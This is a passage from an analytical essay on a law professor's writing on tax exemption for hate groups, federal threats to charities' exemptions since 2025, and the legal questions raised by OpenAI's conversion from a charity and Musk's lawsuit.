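The main objection is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which forbids the government to withhold a benefit because of what someone says. Jones accepted the doctrine but replied that the government must also respect equal protection. In *Can Nonprofits That Help Organize Protests Lose Their Tax Exemptions?* (2024), the law professor Eugene Volokh relied on *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), which struck down a rule denying a property tax exemption to people and groups that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. They too could have kept speaking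 and paid the tax, so *Speiser* rebuts the claim that denying an exemption is harmless. Jones's argument therefore depends on his contested reading of equal protection.

Jones also argued, more narrowly, that the government may define the "education" it pays for and decline to fund anything else. Courts have partly accepted this. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the materials of the National Alliance, a racist organization, were not educational. Three years earlier the same court had ruled for Big Mama Rag, a feminist group, because the IRS's test was too vague.

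Jones's rule also has a serious vagueness problem. He asked whether it would cover groups that want closed borders, or that oppose affirmative action or transgender athletes in women's sports. He answered that the government must meet a heavy burden of proof, and that hard cases do not excuse inaction in clear ones. That is reasonable if the officials applying the rule are cautious, but it offers little reassurance to a borderline group awaiting a decision.

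Jones quotes a further difficulty that Volokh raised in 2019. A hate group could satisfy a test of educational method by picking a few convenient facts or some pseudoscience. Jones welcomed this. He wrote that if Holocaust deniers had to include even a little objective material, the exemption would have served its purpose, because people once prompted to question will follow the logic. This reply undermines his main argument, because if a group can keep its exemption by adding a few facts to its hatred, taxpayers go on funding what he called an invariable violation of equal protection.

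Jones's examples include the Church of Ben Klassen, which preaches racial holy war. HistPhil (2021), a blog on the history of philanthropy, points out that the Court in *Bob Jones* left open whether its rule applies to churches.

### Who could sue

If the IRS refuses to act against a hate group, perhaps for political reasons, someone else would have to sue. A plaintiff needs standing, which normally requires a particular injury of her own, and judges often reject harms that everyone shares. In two cases about the Confederate flag, a federal appeals court reasoned that the display offended citizens of all races equally, so no one could sue. Jones wrote his essay in response to such rulings and offered three ways around them.

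The first is *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), which lets taxpayers challenge federal taxing and spending that violates an explicit constitutional limit. The obstacle is *Arizona Christian School Tuition Organization v. Winn* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a tax credit for donations was not government spending. Jones called the distinction mathematically false, and he has a point, because a state that gives up $500 through a credit loses as much money as one that writes a $500 check. He read *Winn* as really deciding that a widely available credit does not establish a religion. Lower courts, however, must follow what the Court said about credits.

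Jones called the second theory "*Flast-Bob Jones* standing". Before and around *Bob Jones*, courts heard Black taxpayers' challenges to public support for segregated schools, often without mentioning standing. The name is slightly misleading, because the university brought that case. The Mississippi suit of 1969 is a better precedent. *Allen v. Wright* (1984) weighs against the theory, because the Court refused to hear Black parents who complained that the IRS was enforcing the rule too weakly. Jones took *Allen* to mean only that judges will not supervise a nationwide enforcement program. He admitted that both theories are vulnerable.

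His third route is a new statute. More than twenty environmental laws let citizens sue, and Congress could do the same for tax exemption. Jones would limit the right to residents of the state where the group has its headquarters or operates, let the IRS join the case, and have courts award legal fees to discourage harassment. He thought this needed political will more than legal ingenuity. But plaintiffs would still have to show an injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected a suit brought under such an environmental law because the plaintiffs had not shown concrete harm to themselves. A resident whom the group had targeted would have a better case than one who merely lived in the same state.

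### The federal threats since 2025

Jones wrote about an IRS that might be too timid to revoke exemptions, but since 2025 many charities have worried more that the government is too eager to do so. President Trump called for revoking Harvard's exemption on 15 April and 2 May 2025, according to Tenenbaum's *How the IRS Can—and Cannot—Revoke Federal Tax-Exempt Status*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trump Threats to Tax Exempt Status* quoted Trump as calling exemption "a privilege" that many besides Harvard had abused. Environmental groups heard rumors of an order against them, which the White House disavowed. By March 2026, lawyers were preparing for a possible redefinition of charitable purpose that would exclude diversity programs or work to combat climate change, according to TaxProf Blog's *Aprill Presents Once and Future Revocation of Tax Exemption* (2026).

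The case for revoking Harvard's exemption uses premises close to Jones's. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Ending Harvard's Tax-Exempt Status Is Legally and Morally Sound* treats exemption as a subsidy and cites *Bob Jones* to argue that the government may tie it to civil rights. Supporters of revocation also rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling that Harvard's admissions program discriminated by race. If the government must never subsidize unequal protection, an official who believes that Harvard still discriminates would have a duty to revoke its exemption.

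Jones had seen the danger in his 2001 shelter article. He cited David Brennen's fear that the IRS might one day use *Bob Jones* against schools with affirmative action, and he warned against mistaking one person's intuition for public policy. The stricter test he adopted there protects charities better than his later argument. FIRE, a free-speech organization, applies a similar test to Harvard. It stresses that the Court in *Bob Jones* wanted "no doubt" about the violation, and that four administrations had dealt with Bob Jones University's exemption.

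There is no comparable agreement against diversity programs or climate advocacy. Harvard's past admissions policy is a closer case, because the Court has held it unlawful. But universities had relied for decades on earlier rulings that allowed some use of race, so it is hard to say that Harvard was defying a settled policy at the time.

Jones's hate-group essay has one safeguard: it covers only groups that dehumanize people for traits they cannot change, which a climate charity plainly does not do. His claim that the government may define charity and refuse to pay for anything else is more dangerous, because an administration could use it to exclude climate work from the definition. Volokh's rule is safer here. In a post quoted by TaxProf Blog (2025), a scholar who had testified about hate groups, apparently Volokh, wrote that the same analysis forbids other denials based on viewpoint. This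 rule would protect the climate charity, though it would also protect the hate group.

Procedure also offers some protection. The law firm Winston & Strawn's note *Harvard University’s Tax-Exempt Status Challenged* explains that the president cannot revoke an exemption on his own. Federal law also forbids him to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Even so, Verfassungsblog's *Trump’s Threat to Nonprofits* (2025) describes the threats as significant despite their weak legal basis, especially alongside cuts in government funding.

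The events of that spring did not change Jones's mind about hate groups. On 1 August 2025 he published a post in his newsletter, *Jonesing on Nonprofits*, arguing that hate speech is neither charitable nor educational. He contrasted the United States with Britain and Australia, which deny hate groups charitable status. Three days earlier he had written about a proposed court order that would loosen the ban on campaigning by churches. He argued that the First Amendment would not let the government apply the order only to the churches that had sued. His argument for treating speakers equally would also help a university or climate group singled out for its views.

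The foreign comparison helps him less. Neither Britain nor Australia has a First Amendment, and in England and Wales the Charity Commission, which ministers cannot direct, makes the decision. The IRS is part of the Treasury, and the president appoints its commissioner.

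## The Nonprofit Law Prof Blog and OpenAI

Jones has been commenting on charity law online since 2007. On 11 December that year, TaxProf Blog (2007) announced the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog. Its editors were Jones, then at Stetson, and David Brennen of the University of Georgia, one of Jones's casebook co-authors. Five other law professors joined as contributing editors. The blog belonged to the Law Professor Blogs Network, which had more than fifty blogs on different areas of law. Thomson, a legal publisher, sponsored the network, which paid its editors small stipends.

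By May 2024 the blog had thirteen editors. Justia's *May 2024 Notre Dame Law School Top Blawgs* (2024) lists Brennen and Jones first, along with three of the original contributors. The blog had to move the next year, when the network's host, Typepad, closed on 30 September. LawSites' *As Typepad Shuts Down, LexBlog Launches Rescue Operation to Save Nearly 600,000* (2025) describes how LexBlog, a legal publishing company, saved about 224,000 posts from 51 of the network's blogs. LexBlog now carries the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog. In the fall of 2026, the blog's posts covered proposed Treasury rules on discrimination by tax-exempt private schools, the subject of *Bob Jones*.

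Jones's own newsletter, *Jonesing on Nonprofits*, covers many of the same topics in a looser tone. In the summer of 2025 he published a dozen posts there in about ten days. On 31 July he wrote about a Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld the IRS's seizure of a church parsonage to pay a minister couple's taxes. On 4 August he asked whether a tax-exempt hospital that buys naming rights competes unfairly, confers a private benefit or does neither. Later that week he returned to open-source software, which anyone may use and change, with a post about a critic of the IRS's definition of charity. The title of another post from those days is a question, with an expletive, about why people are so mad at civil society.

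### A sale at a fair price

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors. The charity's board controlled the business through a subsidiary that served as general partner, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. Microsoft became a minority owner of the operating company. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, reports that investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, with the rest going to the charity.

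In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the charity's control of its business and make the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. In November, Jones explained the law in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions*. An ordinary business can change its legal form and keep the same owners, but a charity can't, because its trustees don't own its assets. Jones regarded taxpayers as the real owners because they had helped pay for the assets through the charity's tax exemption and its donors' tax deductions.

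A "nonprofit conversion" is therefore a loose name for a sale. The trustees must sell the assets to the new business at fair market value, and the proceeds must still be used for charitable purposes.

Some trustees may also be buyers, which creates a conflict of interest. A trustee who will own 10 percent of the company buying a charity's assets would save about $1 million for every $10 million off the price, while losing nothing as a trustee.

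Jones wanted both the price and the process to be fair. A fair process usually produces a fair price, but a good price does not excuse an unfair process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had violated their duties in approving a sale of stock, even though shareholders received more than the market price. Trustees with a stake in the buyer should leave the negotiation to people who have none. Those negotiators should follow the same steps that protect a board under section 4958. The charity must also explain on its tax return how it valued the assets and whether any trustee became an owner of the successor.

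Jones thought OpenAI was well placed by these standards. Most of its directors were outsiders with no financial interest in the buyer, and the board had hired valuation experts. Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, would reportedly receive equity, so he could take part only as a buyer. Jones concluded that these precautions greatly improved OpenAI's chances of avoiding serious tax or state law challenges.

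He was similarly relaxed when he spoke to Fortune later that month. *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes him as saying that profit and public benefit "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive". If they conflict, the charity's goal must come first. Jones thought this was probably one reason why no attorney general had publicly challenged OpenAI, although Delaware's had already asked the company for details of its plan. He also expected OpenAI and Microsoft to favor a generous price, since a company that had talked up its technology would find it difficult to "lowball the price".

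But the possible prices were far apart. The charity's tax return showed net assets of $21 million, while investors had just valued the business at $157 billion. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told Hetzner that control alone should be worth 20 percent of the business, or more than $30 billion. There was no comparable sale to use as a guide, so even directors with no conflict of interest would have had to rely heavily on judgment.

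### Why the charity needed investors

In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, a 2025 essay in the *Southwestern Law Review*, Jones used OpenAI as a case study to ask whether people who invest for profit can be relied on to give some of it up for the public good.

Jones first argued that OpenAI was not making too much money to be a charity. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had compared it to a group that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest and then becomes a lumber company. Jones replied that the law doesn't limit a charity's profits if they result from its good works; otherwise, Harvard would not be exempt. Charities also need reserves to sustain their work.

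OpenAI had promised to forgo some of the profit it could have made. Jones compared OpenAI to a laboratory looking for a cure for a fatal disease. The laboratory plans to make the cure available to everyone, although it could make a fortune by selling it. It also delays release until it is sure it isn't releasing a fatal virus instead. OpenAI's early commitments to openness and safety required the same two sacrifices.

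Each advance in the technology cost more than the last, and people who might have donated to OpenAI could now invest in its competitors, so OpenAI also turned to investors. Jones dated tax law's acceptance of partnerships between nonprofits and investors to Revenue Ruling 98-15, on hospital joint ventures, but he describes an earlier case in a footnote. In *Plumstead Theatre Society v. Commissioner* (1980), the Tax Court held that a theater group could be tax-exempt even though it had partnered with investors to pay for a play.

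### The limits of legal control

Jones argued that the charity's control of the business, which was meant to protect its mission, failed in November 2023. In his account, the directors fired Altman because they believed he had sacrificed the mission to make profits faster for investors. Researchers who held equity in the business and had job offers from Microsoft threatened to leave. OpenAI could not operate without them, so the directors took Altman back, and most of the directors then left the board. Jones concluded that the charity had legal control but Microsoft had "more potent economic control".

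His account is slightly oversimplified. The board's public complaint was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, not that he had put profit first. Jones also wrote that Microsoft engineered Altman's return, while the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits both Microsoft and OpenAI's employees. The employees' role matters because even a charity with no investors could face the same threat if its staff were hard enough to replace.

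Even so, this is the strongest part of the essay, and it counts against Jones's 2005 rule that the charity should be a joint venture's only general partner. OpenAI's charity was the only general partner, through its subsidiary, and its board still could not replace the chief executive.

The episode also weakens his advice in Bloomberg Law. Directors with no stake in the buyer have no personal reason to accept a low price, but they may have little power to refuse one if the business depends on the buyer's money and staff.

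### The cap on investors' profits

Jones's other main evidence was investors' opposition to the cap on their returns. When OpenAI sought about $7 billion in new investment in 2024, investors wanted it to remove both the charity's control and the cap, which was set at 100 times their investment. Jones considered the cap so high that it was "theoretical, at best", and he reasoned that investors who rejected even that would not accept any limit on their pursuit of profit.

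He illustrated the point with Microsoft, which he said could expect up to $1.3 trillion, or 100 times the $13 billion it had invested. That figure is almost certainly far too high. When OpenAI announced the cap in March 2019, it applied the multiple of 100 to its first round of investors and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Jones also dated Microsoft's whole investment to 2019, but Microsoft put in $1 billion that year, and $10 billion of the total came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

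Other accounts point to a lower figure. Levine (2025) notes in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that different investors had rights to different shares of future profits. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who considered a case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would receive less than 1 percent of that, or under $309 billion.

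The error matters because Jones's argument depends on the cap being out of reach. Ignoring dilution by later investors, someone who invested at a valuation of $157 billion would reach a cap of 100 times only if OpenAI's value rose to about $15.7 trillion, but would reach a cap of 10 times at $1.57 trillion. By late 2024, at least one prominent investor, Kai-Fu Lee, was suggesting that OpenAI might be worth $1 trillion. Some investors may therefore have objected to a limit they thought they might reach.

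OpenAI gave another explanation in a December 2024 blog post quoted by ProMarket, writing that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Ordinary shares are easier to value and sell than a capped claim on profits. Preferring them is still self-interested, but it does not show that investors would refuse every limit meant to benefit the public.

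### Faith in public benefit corporations

The essay then turns to public benefit corporations. Jones argued that even charitably minded investors will act selfishly, and may do so long before profit and the public good directly conflict. At OpenAI, profit and the public good still largely overlapped, since an ordinary company might also have wanted to distribute its technology widely and safely. The investors had given up little more than they would have in a taxable start-up, yet the arrangement failed.

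This gives little reason to expect more from a public benefit corporation, which has a weaker duty. A charity must put its purpose first, while Jones described the investors in a public benefit corporation as needing only to consider the public good as they pursue profit. He called it an act of faith to believe they will do more.

He still thought the effort worthwhile, because criminal and civil law set only a minimum. His example was Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. He wrote that it had violated no criminal laws, yet people blamed it for untold suffering. In fact, Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and 2020. Its history is better evidence that legal penalties can fail to deter a profitable company.

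Jones cites Michael Dorff's book on public benefit corporations. Dorff's *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* recommended writing OpenAI's commitments into the new company's charter, which would make them public and durable. Jones's essay treats the public benefit corporation as a standard form and doesn't consider how far a charter or a regulator could strengthen it.

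### The purpose as well as the price

Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law, and Jill Horwitz, a professor there, argued that a fair price would not be enough. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), they wrote that a charity's founders publicly promise to pursue its stated purpose. Before the board can redirect the assets to another purpose, a court must normally find that the original one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must be as close as possible to the original.

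OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Pursuing that purpose was neither unlawful nor impossible. "Wasteful" applies to a charity with more money than its purpose needs, whereas OpenAI said it had too little. That left "impracticable", and Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that investors' dislike of the charity's control would meet that standard in court. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI.

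Chan Loui and Horwitz also objected to what the charity would do with its money. Under the December 2024 plan, it would give up control of the business and fund work in health care, education and science. If it received $30 billion and spent it all on hospitals, the deal would meet the test in Jones's article, because the price was fair and the proceeds stayed charitable, but it would fail their test, because hospitals have little to do with AGI.

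Chan Loui and Horwitz would have let the charity give up its role as parent company on three conditions: it received fair value, including payment for lost control; most of its directors had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners; and it monitored AI companies and reported on them. The first two conditions are close to Jones's requirements for price and process. His article has no counterpart to the third, which keeps the charity working on its original purpose.

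They had the better argument on this point. Jones was writing mainly about tax law, which requires that money stay charitable, but the decision on OpenAI's plan lay with state attorneys general, who also protect a charity's particular purpose.

### The restructuring of 2025

Jones's essay calls the loss of the charity's control a fait accompli. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group opposed to the original plan, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the change might be a step in the right direction. But OpenAI had published few details, and Delaware law would by default let the new company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

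The Delaware attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, completed her review on 28 October 2025. She said a long, intensive negotiation had produced a structure requiring "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints and removes the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

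The outcome fits only part of Jones's analysis. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation without a court fight with the states, as he had thought it could. Investors also got rid of the cap. But they accepted the charity's legal control, which he had said they would not. They may have done so because the events of 2023 had shown them how little that control could restrain the business.

Besides a fair price, the attorneys general asked for conditions on safety and the choice of directors, which are closer to Chan Loui and Horwitz's concern with purpose. Jones had written that trustees' duties are most often enforced through federal tax law, but in this case the two states did the negotiating.

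It is harder to say whether the price was fair, because the foundation probably did well if OpenAI's success is moderate and badly if it is enormous. The foundation received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. That is far more than Weissman had asked for, and the foundation also kept control. But it gave up its right to everything above the investors' caps. In Lovely's scenario of a $30.9 trillion company, the old structure would have given the charity the vast majority of the value, while 26 percent comes to about $8 trillion.

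Chan Loui and Horwitz's demand for independence fared worse. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, quoted critics who complained that the foundation and the company shared leaders and that the foundation's wealth depended on one stock. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, defended the connection by saying that the foundation gains as the company succeeds. That is true, but the prospect of those gains also gives the foundation a financial reason not to slow the company down, the conflict Jones had wanted to keep out of the sale.

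### The verdict in Musk's suit

Musk had sued in 2024, and the trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. He sought $150 billion and told the jury that making it acceptable "to loot a charity" would destroy charitable giving in America, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*.

On 18 May the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Atkins (2026) notes in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* that their decision was advisory, meaning it did not bind the judge.

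The verdict therefore doesn't show whether Jones was right to dismiss Musk's comparison with the lumber company. The defense had also argued that Musk's donations were too general to create a charitable trust and pointed to the foundation's stake, by then worth about $200 billion, according to Law360, but the jury didn't decide either point.

Jones had called taxpayers the real owners of a charity's assets, but taxpayers normally cannot sue to protect those assets, so the public depended on the attorneys general. After the verdict, Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) called on both attorneys general to explain why they had approved the restructuring.
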